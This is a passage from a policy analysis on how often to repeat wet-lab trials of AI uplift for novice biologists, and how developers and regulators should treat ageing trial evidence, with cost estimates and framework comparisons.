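In the control arm, 14 of 76 people (18%) succeeded at cloning. If 25 of the 77 people in the AI arm (32%) had succeeded, instead of 12, the ratio of the AI arm's success rate to the control arm's would have been about 1.8 instead of 0.85. The difference would have been barely statistically significant, with a one-sided P value of about 0.04.

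The effect on the trial's main outcome would have been less clear, because participants also had to succeed at cell culture and virus production. Four of the 12 successful cloners completed all three core tasks. If the same share of 25 successful cloners had done so, about eight people in the AI arm would have finished, compared with five controls. Better cloning advice alone could not have produced more than 14 finishers, because only 14 people in the AI arm succeeded at virus production.

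The figure of 25 is probably too high. The people who chose correctly despite unreliable advice may have been more careful or more able than those who didn't, and so more likely to succeed at the bench. In the control arm, Hong and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The pattern in the AI arm was similar but not statistically significant. If the 31 people with unworkable plans had received correct advice and succeeded at half the rate of the others, there would have been about 18 successes rather than 25. That would be a success rate about 1.3 times the control arm's, a difference this trial could easily have missed.

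Chance adds more uncertainty. The 95% interval for a success rate of 12 in 29 runs from about 26% to 59%. That range would mean 15 to 36 successes among all 60 people, before allowing for differences in ability.

Some effects would push the other way. Better models might have drawn in some of the 17 people who never requested materials. Correct advice early would have left more time for repeated attempts, and newer models might also give better help at the bench. The records provide little evidence of how large these gains might be. The difference in ability is easier to believe, because choosing correctly with poor help is a sign of ability.

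Even a more careful projection couldn't replace a new trial. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) argues that people should read AI safety evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. SecureBio and RAND measured which plans people used and how good the models' advice was. Those measurements support the claim that wrong advice probably led to fewer successes in the AI arm, but they don't establish the uplift from a 2026 model, because nobody used one in the laboratory. With a different model, participants would have asked different follow-up questions, and some would have ignored good advice.

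Computer-based tests of cloning advice have a similar limit. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tests how well models plan cloning work, using a simulator and a model as a grader. Each model gets one fixed request from a scientist and can't ask questions or revise its plan after a failure. The paper acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't directly measure whether models improve results in the lab. A novice's request would also usually be less clear than a scientist's.

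### Whether users are getting better with AI

People may get more from the same model as they gain experience with it, so the result of a trial with beginners could become outdated even if the model never changed. Hong and colleagues expect novices' ability to get help from models to change with familiarity. There is little evidence on how large this effect is in biology.

Active Site's trial can't show the effect of training because everyone received the same four hours of it. People with more previous AI experience didn't benefit significantly more from the models in cell culture (P = 0.12). Participants who uploaded more images weren't more successful either (odds ratio 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.52). These results come from one task and from people who mostly didn't know what a good answer would look like, so they don't rule out a benefit from thorough training.

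In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, people with models improved their answers on most benchmarks as they spent longer on a question, while the controls' scores barely changed. Persisting with one problem isn't the same as becoming more skilled over months, but the result suggests that a patient user gets more from a model than someone who accepts the first reply.

The same study found that novices often misjudged which help was valuable. Only 12% said finding errors was the most useful thing the models did, while 35% said explaining concepts was. Yet access to models made major corrections much more common in answers, and Zhang and colleagues think these corrections may account for more of the improvement than explanations do. Novices also remained overconfident with models, and were right only about 45% of the time when they reported complete confidence, compared with about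 35% for controls. A short course could teach people to ask a model to check their plan, and to keep checking when they feel sure. Nobody has tested whether such a course would improve results in a laboratory.

Outside biology, *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an analysis by Stanford researchers of 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's models. Something went wrong in about half of them, often because the user asked vaguely, the model guessed, and both then built on the guess. Challenging the model's reasoning helped 81.5% of the time, and rewording the request was less effective. People could quickly learn to challenge models in this way. However, the conversations weren't an experiment, and users who challenge a model may already know enough to see that it is wrong.

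The same problem affects a figure from Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its models. *Why experts don’t trust AI, even as nearly everyone uses it* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the sophistication of prompts correlates strongly with the quality of the output (r > 0.92). People who write sophisticated prompts probably know more about their subject, so the correlation doesn't show how much a novice would gain from a course in prompting.

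Frequent use doesn't necessarily build skill, either. *Generative AI hasn't changed learning*, a review of research on higher education by An, Baumer and colleagues, concludes that AI appears to help experts but doesn't help novices develop expertise to the same degree. Students who use it to get answers, rather than to refine their understanding, make slower progress. A novice who relied on a model for eight weeks could get better at prompting while learning less of the biology needed to recognise a bad answer.

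Laboratory experience may improve a person's use of AI more than prompting lessons do, because someone who can name a problem can ask the model a much better question about it. Jia and colleagues estimate that learning to spot common problems, such as contamination or a low yield, takes weeks to months.

Practice with models probably increases uplift, but no study shows by how much for laboratory work. In his essay for METR (2026), Righetti lists getting novices to learn to use new models well as one of the challenges for future trials. If newer models cope with poor prompts, as SecureBio and RAND found, skill in prompting may matter less than it did in 2025.

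### Tools that arrive after the trial

Tools can raise uplift without a change in the model or effort by the user. Active Site's participants had only chat products, so they had to move information between the model, the inventory and the bench themselves. A program that analysed the DNA sequences and returned a single checked list of materials could have prevented many of the planning failures in the cloning task.

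Developers are moving in this direction with agents, AI systems that carry out several steps and use other software along the way. Experts who spoke to the Frontier Model Forum for its July 2026 brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, thought agents could substantially reduce the expertise people need to use advanced biological tools. The brief lists agents choosing the right tool and operating it without help among the ways this could happen. An agent may find and run a specialised program for someone who doesn't know it exists.

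Computer-based tests can already measure some of this ability. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares AI agents with biologists who had PhDs and at least two years of coding experience. The leading models consistently matched or outperformed the biologists on well-documented technical procedures, but results were more mixed on tasks that needed creativity. SecureBio concludes that AI is widening access to certain technical steps but can't yet automate the whole process. On one coding task from the same benchmark, novices in Zhang and colleagues' study averaged 0.778 with models and 0.167 without.

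Tools for the physical part of the work are less developed. Hong and colleagues suggest interfaces that guide users towards better prompts, and augmented reality that could display instructions over what a person sees at the bench. Such tools might help with steps where a correct written answer isn't enough. No wet-lab uplift trial has tested one, so the size of the effect is unknown.

A developer that relies on an old trial has to consider what other companies have built around its model since then. The same model, built into a new AI laboratory assistant, could give much more help than it gave in the trial, and the developer might not know that the assistant exists.

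### When the control arm has AI too

Active Site's trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues both kept their control groups from using AI, including the summaries that search engines now put above their results. This gave the control groups a form of internet access that many people no longer use.

If the control group can use ordinary search with its AI features, measured uplift can fall even as people become more capable with or without the model being tested. Suppose that 10% of controls and 20% of people with a leading model succeed in one trial, a gain of 10 percentage points. By a later trial, search engines give better AI answers, and the rates are 25% and 30%. The gain has halved to five points, although both success rates have risen. A developer that looked only at uplift could wrongly conclude that the danger had fallen.

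The smaller gain would still be a useful measure of how much the new model adds to what people can already get. But it wouldn't suit OpenAI's 2021 baseline, which requires a control arm without AI.

Denying controls AI no longer recreates 2021 exactly, though, because the people have changed. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. AI improved people's results while they had it, but those who lost access after about 10 minutes of use did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

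If the same thing happens in a laboratory, controls who normally rely on AI could do worse than novices who had never used it. The trial would then overstate uplift relative to the 2021 baseline, because part of the gap would come from taking AI away. Liu and colleagues studied short mental tasks, and people might adjust to working alone during an eight-week trial. But persistence matters a lot when most first attempts fail, so a small loss could noticeably lower the control group's success rate.

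Researchers can't easily avoid the problem by recruiting people who have never used AI, because such people are becoming harder to find and may differ in other ways from the novices a developer is worried about. A better design would have two control arms, one without AI and one with ordinary search and whatever AI features it includes. The researchers could also record how much each person used AI before the trial, and publish the success rate in every arm as well as the differences between arms. Readers could then see whether uplift fell because people did worse with the model or because they did better without it.

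### Separating the model from the user

If a trial in 2027 used newer models and better-trained participants, and more people succeeded, nobody could tell which change was responsible. The cause would affect what a developer does. If the newer models had a large effect, the old result would be a poor guide to any newer model. If training made most of the difference, the old result would have understated the risk even from the original model, once people learned to use it well.

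Researchers could separate the effect of the model from the effect of participants' training by randomly assigning people to four groups. Two groups use the old model and two use the new one. With each model, one group receives thorough training and the other only a basic introduction. The table shows invented success rates for such a trial.

| | Basic introduction | Thorough training |
|---|---|---|
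| Old model | 16% | 26% |
| New model | 32% | 36% |

With a basic introduction, people do 16 percentage points better with the new model than with the old one. With thorough training, they do only 10 points better. Training adds 10 points with the old model and 4 with the new one, which is the pattern to expect if newer models mainly compensate for poor prompts. If a repeat of the trial changed both the model and the training at once, the result would rise from 16% to 36%, and the trial could not show how much of the 20-point rise came from each.

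Training users might instead help more with the new model than with the old one, for example because skilled users can give it longer and more complex tasks. A trial of beginners would then underestimate what a determined user could achieve, and the error would grow with each generation of models.

For a fair comparison, the researchers have to assign the training rather than compare people who are already good or bad at using AI. Training should use laboratory problems that don't appear in the trial, and should last much longer than Active Site's four hours. The other groups would need to spend the same amount of time on general laboratory reading, so that the effect of extra biology study isn't mistaken for skill with AI. The trial also needs a fifth group without AI, because comparing the four groups with models shows differences between models and between users, but not the uplift from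 either model.

This design measures the effects of both the model and training with the same participants. In the example, averaging over training, the success rate is 21% with the old model and 34% with the new one. By the approximation used earlier for sample sizes, detecting that difference takes about 70 people in each of the four groups. Testing whether training matters more with one model than the other takes many more people. Detecting the six-point difference in the example would take more than 1,300 per group, and even a 20-point difference would take about 120. A realistic trial could therefore measure both average effects, but would detect only a very large interaction between model and training.

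Researchers also need access to the old model to run the comparison, and they lose it when the developer retires the model. Active Site's 2025 results couldn't replace a new test of the old model, because those participants came from a different group with less experience of AI, and the internet they used has since changed. A developer could keep a retired model's weights and give approved researchers access to the version the original participants used, which had no safety classifiers. But reproducing the 2025 AI arm would require all three companies whose models the participants used to cooperate. An open-weight model would be a more dependable reference for future trials, since nobody can withdraw it.

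## How often to repeat a trial

Researchers could start a new trial on a fixed date, when models have improved by a set amount, or when users have new skills or tools. They could also run one continuous trial in which new participants always get the newest models. Each option misses something. The most practical schedule is probably a trial every six months, with smaller tests in between that can prompt an earlier trial.

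### A fixed calendar

Luca Righetti proposes running a trial every six months in his essay for METR, and suggests that trials could become more frequent over time. With fixed dates, researchers can book a laboratory, recruit participants and keep a trained team together. A developer can't put off the trial by arguing that its latest model is only a small upgrade. A fixed schedule also accounts for changes that nobody measures well, such as users' growing skill with AI.

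However, models don't improve at a steady rate. A much stronger model released just after a trial begins may go untested until the next trial, almost six months later. If models improve little in those six months, researchers could spend a lot of money confirming what they already knew.

The results are also old by the time anyone can use them. Active Site's trial began on 26 June 2025, and Hong and colleagues reported it on 18 February 2026, almost eight months later. Developers then have to rely on a result until the next one appears. Evidence age is the time between the start of the latest reported trial and the decision that relies on it, and it peaks just before a new report:

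greatest evidence age = time from start to report + interval between trials

| Interval between trials | Time from start to report | Greatest evidence age | Gain on Epoch AI's index in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 months | 20 months | 23–25 points |
| 12 months | 3 months | 15 months | 18–19 points |
| 6 months | 8 months | 14 months | 16–18 points |
| 6 months | 3 months | 9 months | about 11 points |

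When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, Active Site's evidence was more than 16 months old. Yearly trials wouldn't have helped, because a second trial that began in June 2026 would still have been months from reporting. If a trial had begun every six months, the latest one to report would have begun in late December 2025, and the evidence would have been less than 11 months old.

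Faster reporting helps almost as much as more frequent trials. With yearly trials, cutting the reporting time from eight months to three would reduce the maximum age of the latest available results from 20 months to 15. Running trials every six months instead, with reporting still taking eight months, would reduce it to 14 months but require twice as many trials.

Three months would be a tight schedule. The laboratory phase took Active Site eight weeks, which would leave less than five weeks for everything else. A team that reused its tasks and analysis code might get the main result to developers within three months and publish the full paper later. A close reading of the participants' conversations would take longer. Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis more than 16 months after the trial began.

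Slow reporting also makes it harder to learn from one trial before starting the next. If trials start every six months and take eight months to report, each one begins before the previous results are out. The researchers could then repeat a design flaw, such as a task that almost nobody can finish.

### What the index can and cannot show

The last column of the table converts the age of the evidence into how much AI models have progressed over that time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark scores into a Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the rise in the best score at about 15 points a year, and an update from September 2026 puts it at 14. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. Evidence that is 14 months old could therefore be about as far behind the newest models as GPT-5 was behind Astra.

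A rise in a general index is only a rough guide to how much more help a novice would get in a laboratory. It can rise because models have become better at mathematics or programming, which may make little difference to lab work. A small rise could matter a lot if the new model stops making one mistake that used to ruin the task. In Active Site's cloning task, for instance, correcting a few errors might have changed the result more than a large improvement elsewhere.

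The index also measures models on their own, and novices often score below the models they use, so a 10-point increase doesn't correspond to any fixed increase in laboratory success. Such an increase is a reason to check the old trial result, but it can't be used to estimate what a new trial would find.

### Waiting for models to improve

A capability trigger starts a new trial when models have improved by a set amount. This avoids wasting a trial on models that have barely changed, and makes trials more frequent if progress speeds up.

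Anthropic used such a trigger for its general capability assessments. Its 2025 policy required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model it had fully assessed. Anthropic defined this partly as a fourfold increase in effective compute. This measure combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, so a fourfold increase improves a model as much as training the original design with four times the computing power.

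The company had no similar measure for improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning, better prompting and software built around the model. It therefore used calendar time, and required a new assessment after six months' worth of these improvements had accumulated. A trigger for repeating wet-lab trials would have the same problem, because many of the changes that matter to a novice have no agreed unit of measurement.

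A trigger can also come too late. Suppose a new trial starts when the best model has gained 10 points on Epoch AI's index since the last trial began. At the current pace, that takes eight to nine months. If the new trial takes eight months to report, the old evidence will be 16 to 17 months old, older than it would be with trials every six months. If progress were twice as fast, the next trial would start after about four months but would still take eight months to report. The trigger therefore has to be low enough to allow for progress during the trial.

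Small upgrades add up, so a developer also has to compare each release with the last model tested, not just with its predecessor. The 2025 policy compared new models with the last fully assessed model. Anthropic's current policy requires an extra risk analysis when a newly released model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has already analysed publicly. That baseline suits a written analysis, but when deciding whether to repeat a wet-lab trial, a developer should compare the new model with the strongest model in the last trial, however many models it has analysed since.

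A biology benchmark would be a more relevant trigger than a general index, but it would stop working once the benchmark was saturated.

### Waiting for users or tools to change

A trigger based on tools and users would cover changes that a capability trigger could miss, such as new software built around an old model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar rule for OpenAI's own products. It requires new testing if the company significantly changes how it offers an existing model, such as by allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, and the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply as a result.

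OpenAI knows when it adds a feature, but other companies' tools are harder to track, and users' skill is harder still. No one publishes a regular measure of how well novices use AI for laboratory work, and their skill probably improves too gradually for anyone to tell exactly when a new trial becomes necessary.

Specific events would be better triggers for a repeat trial than a vague rule such as "repeat the trial when user behaviour changes substantially", which would leave the decision to whoever has to pay for the trial. For example, a trial could become due when a widely available tool lets a novice check a whole experimental plan without specialist software, or when a product starts giving live guidance from a camera at the bench. Any list of events would inevitably miss some inventions, so it works better alongside a regular schedule than in place of one.

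### Enrolling participants continuously

In a footnote to his essay for METR, Righetti mentions a "continuous" trial as an option when decision-makers need constant evidence. The laboratory and staff would stay in place, and new participants would join as new models came out, so some would always be working with recent models. If each person took eight weeks and the team scored the work quickly, the latest results could be only about three months old.

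The main weakness is that too few people would test each model. Suppose 30 people join each month, half with the newest model and half without AI. Detecting a rise of 15 percentage points from Active Site's low baseline requires about 64 people per arm, and recruiting them would take more than four months. Anthropic announced the successor to Fable 5.1 after ten weeks, by which time only about 35 people would have started with Fable 5.1. To get a useful result, the researchers would have to combine data from several models. They could then say whether recent models help novices, but not how much any one model does.

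In Active Site's trial, people in the AI arm got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only after weeks of learning with other models, so the trial can't isolate the effect of either new model. In a continuous trial, each person should keep the same model throughout.

The researchers also have to recruit controls at the same time as the people they are compared with. Otherwise, a difference between spring and autumn recruits could look like an effect of the model. If the researchers check the data repeatedly, they need a rule for doing so. If they ran an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate at five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm would rise to about 14%. They can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check, but the trial then needs more people.

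Continuous enrolment would suit a well-funded centre that shares its results among several developers. Separate trials are probably easier for a small team to run well.

### Intervals in developers' frameworks

Anthropic has tried several intervals for its general risk assessments, and its experience helps show how often is too often. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary on an earlier rewrite of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, quotes the original 2023 rule, which required Anthropic to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months.

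In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the extra time had produced better tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In a statement quoted in the commentary, Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones. The commentary described the new rule as weaker and called for a firm commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

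| Framework | Regular interval | Other trigger | What the developer repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 3 months | Fourfold effective compute | Capability evaluations |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 6 months of accumulated improvements after training | Fourfold effective compute | Full capability assessment, ideally finished within about a month |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 3–6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model | Risk report, or an analysis of the new model |
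| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | None | New frontier model, major change in deployment, or unexpected gain in capability | Automated evaluations, with deeper studies if needed |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | At least every 6 months | Changes after training, or new integrations that raise risk | Review of whether to update the model report |

The details in the last row come from Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, which links the six-month review to EU rules. Google DeepMind aims to act before a model reaches a critical capability level, so it has to test early enough to tell when a model is getting close to one.

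None of the intervals in the table applies to wet-lab trials. A developer that issues a risk report every three to six months can still rely on two-year-old laboratory evidence, as long as it has reconsidered that evidence. The 2025 policy also required Anthropic to re-approve its strongest safeguards at least once a year, but Anthropic could do this without a new trial.

The Preparedness Framework comes closest to a sensible division of labour. OpenAI uses quick automated tests for frequent releases and "deep dives", such as biology wet-lab studies, to check whether those tests can be trusted. The framework calls for periodic deep dives but doesn't specify how often. Setting a maximum age for evidence would fill that gap. For example, OpenAI could stop relying on a laboratory result after 14 months. Trials every six months could meet that limit even if their results took as long to report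 as Active Site's did.

Anthropic's difficulty with running evaluations every three months is also a reason not to repeat wet-lab trials too often. Its teams felt rushed even though most of their evaluations were much quicker than an eight-week laboratory study.

### Bridging tests between trials

A bridging test is a smaller, quicker test of whether an old trial's result still applies to a new model. It can show before the next scheduled trial that the old result has become unreliable, but it can't replace a full trial.

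The cheapest kind of repeat reuses participants' questions from an earlier trial. Researchers store the trial's conversations and choose points where the advice decided whether the participant could continue. They give a new model the same questions, along with everything the participant had told the original model. They ask each question several times and grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The developer shouldn't have access to the questions beforehand, because it could train a model on them.

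The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues shows how to choose these points. They started with the choice of materials for cloning, which was essential to success, suited to a model's help and easy to check. The same criteria would work for other tasks. They exclude decisions on which experts might disagree, and physical steps where good advice may not have been enough.

In Active Site's AI arm, 31 people made a final attempt with a plan that couldn't work. If a new model had given half of them correct advice, and they had then succeeded at the same 41% rate as people with workable plans, about six more would have succeeded at cloning. That would have raised the AI arm's total from 12 to about 18, compared with 14 in the slightly smaller control arm. A reasonable rule would be to bring the full trial forward if a new model corrects at least half of the errors that led to unworkable plans.

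That threshold is a judgment, but waiting for a much larger projected effect would be a mistake. Even correct advice for everyone who requested materials would have raised cloning success by only about 14 percentage points over the controls. This test could therefore never meet a 15-point threshold, although better advice might also have helped at the bench in ways the test doesn't measure. SecureBio and RAND found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, so there is already a good case for running the next full trial soon.

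Stored questions can't show what participants would have asked a better model next, or whether they would have followed its advice successfully.

A short single-task trial covers some of that gap. New participants attempt one task from the full trial, some with the new model and some without it. Cloning is a good candidate because 18% of controls succeeded, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 70 people per arm, compared with about 250 for the whole sequence. However, if people had only a week or two, fewer would probably succeed, so the trial would need more participants or an easier version of the task.

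If the AI arm does clearly better, with the whole confidence interval above zero, the researchers should bring the full trial forward. They shouldn't wait for a doubling on the single task. If success at three tasks were independent, an increase of only 26% on each would double the rate of completing all three:

1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 ≈ 2

A short trial is too small to rule out a 26% increase over the controls' cloning rate, since detecting one would take almost 900 people per arm. A null result therefore can't justify postponing a full trial, although a positive result can justify running one early.

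The last kind of bridging test is a fixed comparison arm, in which some participants in every new trial use the same old model. If they do much better than earlier participants did with it, the change must come from the participants, their tools, the rest of the internet or the way the researchers ran the trial. The old result would then be out of date even for the old model, and the researchers should run the next full trial sooner. If only the people with the new model do better, the new model is the more likely cause.

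Researchers could also use the fixed arm to estimate uplift without recruiting new controls, by adding the new model's advantage over the old one to the old model's advantage over its original controls. But this sum is less precise than a direct comparison because it combines the statistical error of two comparisons. With about 76 people per arm and success rates near 7%, the margin of error is roughly 8 percentage points for a direct comparison and about 11 for the sum. The sum is also valid only if the old model's uplift hasn't changed, so a full trial still needs a new control arm without AI.

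### What a repeat would cost

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. A repeat should be cheaper because the researchers can reuse their tested tasks, scoring procedures and analysis code.

Righetti notes in his essay for METR that most of the costs are fixed, but a larger trial would still cost considerably more. As an invented split, suppose $1.2 million of the original cost was fixed and the other $0.7 million depended on the number of participants. A trial with 500 people, enough for two arms that could detect a doubling, would then cost about $3.5 million.

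Righetti compares the trial's cost with that of two well-known biology benchmarks. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, cost $2.9 million. The trial cost almost five times as much as the virology test and about a third less than LAB-Bench.

Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model for very little money. But Righetti argues that most benchmarks can no longer help rule out risk after a few months, because models overtake the experts. If a $0.4 million benchmark helped rule out risk for six months, replacing it would cost $0.8 million a year. Two trials a year at the original price would cost $3.8 million. On these figures, trials, which provide evidence that no benchmark can, still cost more than a series of cheap benchmarks, but no more than a new LAB-Bench every nine months.

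Righetti thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money, especially people who can run the operations. Four people worked for more than a year on the first trial, designing and piloting the tasks, obtaining ethics approval, recruiting 153 participants and keeping the laboratory running for two months. He expects later trials to take less preparation, but new tasks will bring new problems. Someone also still has to read hundreds of pages of conversations to find where models gave wrong advice.

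Righetti helped run the trial, and his essay advertises jobs at Active Site, so he has an interest in a larger programme. His point about staff is still convincing. If trials ran every six months, a team that takes eight months to report would be preparing or running one trial while analysing another. It would need more than four people, or a second team. Hiring people for each trial and letting them go afterwards would waste the experience that makes a repeat quicker. He suggests that AI companies pool their contributions to support permanent teams, which would also keep developers from competing for the same few specialists.

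### If safeguards are already on by default

A developer that will apply strong safeguards whatever the trial finds might object that none of this is worth the money. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as CB-1. In the system card for Mythos 5, it says that whether a model has crossed a threshold becomes "less load-bearing" when Anthropic already has the safeguards needed to keep risk low. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* similarly treats both models in that release as High in biology and gives them the same safeguards as before.

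The objection is right that if the developer will switch the safeguards on in any case, a trial that finds clear uplift among novices won't change that decision. But the developer still has to decide how strong the safeguards should be.

The same safeguards could be adequate for one model and inadequate for another, depending on how much uplift each model gives. Suppose 5% of people trying to misuse a model get past its safeguards. If the model doubles those people's chance of success, the risk from the whole group rises by 5%. If it makes them 20 times as likely to succeed, the risk nearly doubles. A developer that doesn't know the uplift can't tell how much it should spend on finding ways around its classifiers or protecting the weights from theft.

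Trials can also help a developer decide what its classifiers should block. If models clearly help novices with one kind of task and not another, the developer can focus its blocking on the first and consider allowing more harmless questions about the second. It would need to check that experienced users don't gain more from those answers than novices do. Step-by-step results would be particularly useful because they show where people with models get further than the controls.

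A company can also use trial results to decide who gets a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic already vets biologists for wider access, and OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes Rosalind Biodefense, a programme announced in May 2026 to help trusted developers build defences against biological threats and pandemics. If a trial found little uplift without safeguards, a company could reasonably admit more people with lighter checks. If it found a large effect, the company would have to vet applicants more carefully and monitor what they did. A trial with novices is most relevant to applicants with little laboratory experience, so decisions about expert teams need separate evidence.

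Finally, Anthropic's current policy requires each risk report to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. Without a recent trial, the company can still publish the report on time, but it has to guess how much its models would help a novice who got past the safeguards, which is one of the most important numbers in the report.

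## What regulators and public institutes could require or run

The EU, California and New York have laws about assessing the risks of the most capable AI models, but none requires a wet-lab trial. Developers decide whether to pay for one and how long to rely on its result. Regulators could require trials, or require developers to state how old their laboratory evidence is and explain why it still applies. A public body could also run the trials itself.

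### What the EU rules require

Under Article 55(1) of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Act doesn't specify which tests to use.

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign voluntarily, requires every signatory to assess the risk that its model could help someone make biological weapons. CSET writes that regulators will presume a company that follows the Code complies with the EU AI Act, but the Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according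 to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the code's signatories commit to state-of-the-art evaluations, such as benchmarks, red teaming (deliberate attempts to get harmful results from a model) and human uplift studies. These are only examples, so a company can choose other methods. A company that runs an uplift study can have people write plans instead of doing laboratory work.

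The Code's recitals, which guide its interpretation, limit this choice. They expect companies to use at least the state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Biology benchmarks can no longer conclusively rule it out for flagship models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, could therefore argue that a company needs laboratory evidence. The company could reply that the only large trial so far was imprecise, and that nobody can run one for every release. These are good reasons not to demand a trial of each model, but they don't justify ignoring a recent shared trial.

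The Code's timetable also allows signatories to use old evidence. Signatories run quick tests at trigger points, which they can define by time, computing power or user access, and complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. They don't have to repeat earlier work that is "still appropriate". They reassess their overall safety framework at least every 12 months. For models among the most capable on the market, they also update the model report, which sets out the risk assessment for the AI Office, at least every six months. They can skip this update in some cases, such as when the model hasn't changed.

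A company also has to update its model report if new developments seriously weaken the external validity of its evaluations, meaning how well the results apply outside the test. One such development is SecureBio and RAND's finding that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held novices back. A company that cited Active Site's trial as evidence of low uplift would have to address this finding in its report, but could do so in a few paragraphs, without new laboratory work.

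The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed, or the company searches early and still can't find anyone qualified. It treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. That is longer than the week or so SecureBio had with GPT-5.5, but only half as long as the laboratory phase of Active Site's trial.

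### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons, and how they use outside evaluators. They must review the framework every year. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

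A company could meet these duties with benchmarks alone, as long as it described them accurately. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A company would be taking a legal risk if it claimed that Active Site's trial had shown its 2026 model to be harmless, but it would probably be legally safe if it described the trial's age and limits.

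New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the Californian law and doesn't add a requirement for laboratory testing. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

### Four duties a regulator could impose

A regulator that wanted more laboratory evidence could require each developer to run a trial or join a pooled one. It could instead leave trials voluntary and regulate how developers use the results, by requiring them to disclose the age and limits of their evidence or justify relying on a trial of an older model. The staff times in the table are rough estimates.

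| Duty | Cost to a small developer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Run a trial | $1.9 million or more, a specialist team and months of delay | Whether the trial is large enough to be informative |
| Join a pooled trial | A share of the cost, which can be tiny if fees depend on revenue | What to do about specialised models and models released between trials |
| Disclose the age and limits of the evidence | A few days of staff time | Whether the evidence is good enough to justify release |
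| Justify relying on an older model's trial | A few weeks of expert time, and perhaps a bridging test | Who decides whether the justification is sound |

If a regulator required only that developers run a trial, a developer could recruit ten people, find no significant difference and report that it had complied. The regulator would also have to set a decision margin and require enough participants to show that uplift is below it. At Active Site's baseline, ruling out a doubling takes about 175 people per arm. With the invented cost split used earlier, in which $1.2 million is fixed, a trial of 350 people would cost about $2.8 million.

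A company at California's revenue limit could afford that, since it would be less than 0.6% of its annual revenue. For a start-up with $20 million in revenue, it would be 14%. The EU rules could eventually cover many smaller companies, because they presume systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The chairs who led the drafting said in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties, and warned that the compute limit could soon cover hundreds of models. If a hundred companies each had to run a 350-person trial, they would need 35,000 novices in total.

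Pooling removes most of this burden. Suppose the industry ran two 350-person trials a year for a total of $5.6 million. If ten companies split the cost equally, each would pay $560,000, which is still a lot for the start-up. If they paid in proportion to revenue and their combined revenue were $100 billion, the start-up would pay about $1,100. This arrangement would fit the EU rules well, because the Code encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure and allows small companies to comply in simpler ways.

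A legal duty would also stop companies from benefiting from pooled trials without paying for them. Once the results are published, every developer can use them, so each has a reason to let the others fund the trial. But the largest contributors would probably have the most influence over which models and tasks the trial included. A small company with a specialised biology model might find nothing in the trial that resembled its product, and would then still need its own evidence.

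Disclosure is the cheapest of the four options. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, for example, it could have stated that the latest published trial began in June 2025, tested novices with models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and couldn't rule out that the models doubled the novices' success rate. Readers would have learned how little current laboratory evidence there was, which few of them could work out from a long system card, and the release could still have gone ahead. If every company copied the same paragraph, people might stop reading it, but the repeated text would still show that nobody had run a new trial.

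Regulators could go further and require a developer to justify relying on an old trial. The developer would have to compare its new model with the strongest one in the trial, test whether the new model still makes the same critical mistakes, and account for new tools and better-trained users. This would be easy for a small developer whose model is clearly weaker than one already cleared by a trial, and hardest for the companies building the most capable models, which can also best afford a new trial.

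Regulators need technical staff who can recognize and reject a poor justification. Without them, a regulator would mostly be checking that the document exists. The Code's chairs want the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, and they cite the UK AI Security Institute as a model for recruiting technical experts.

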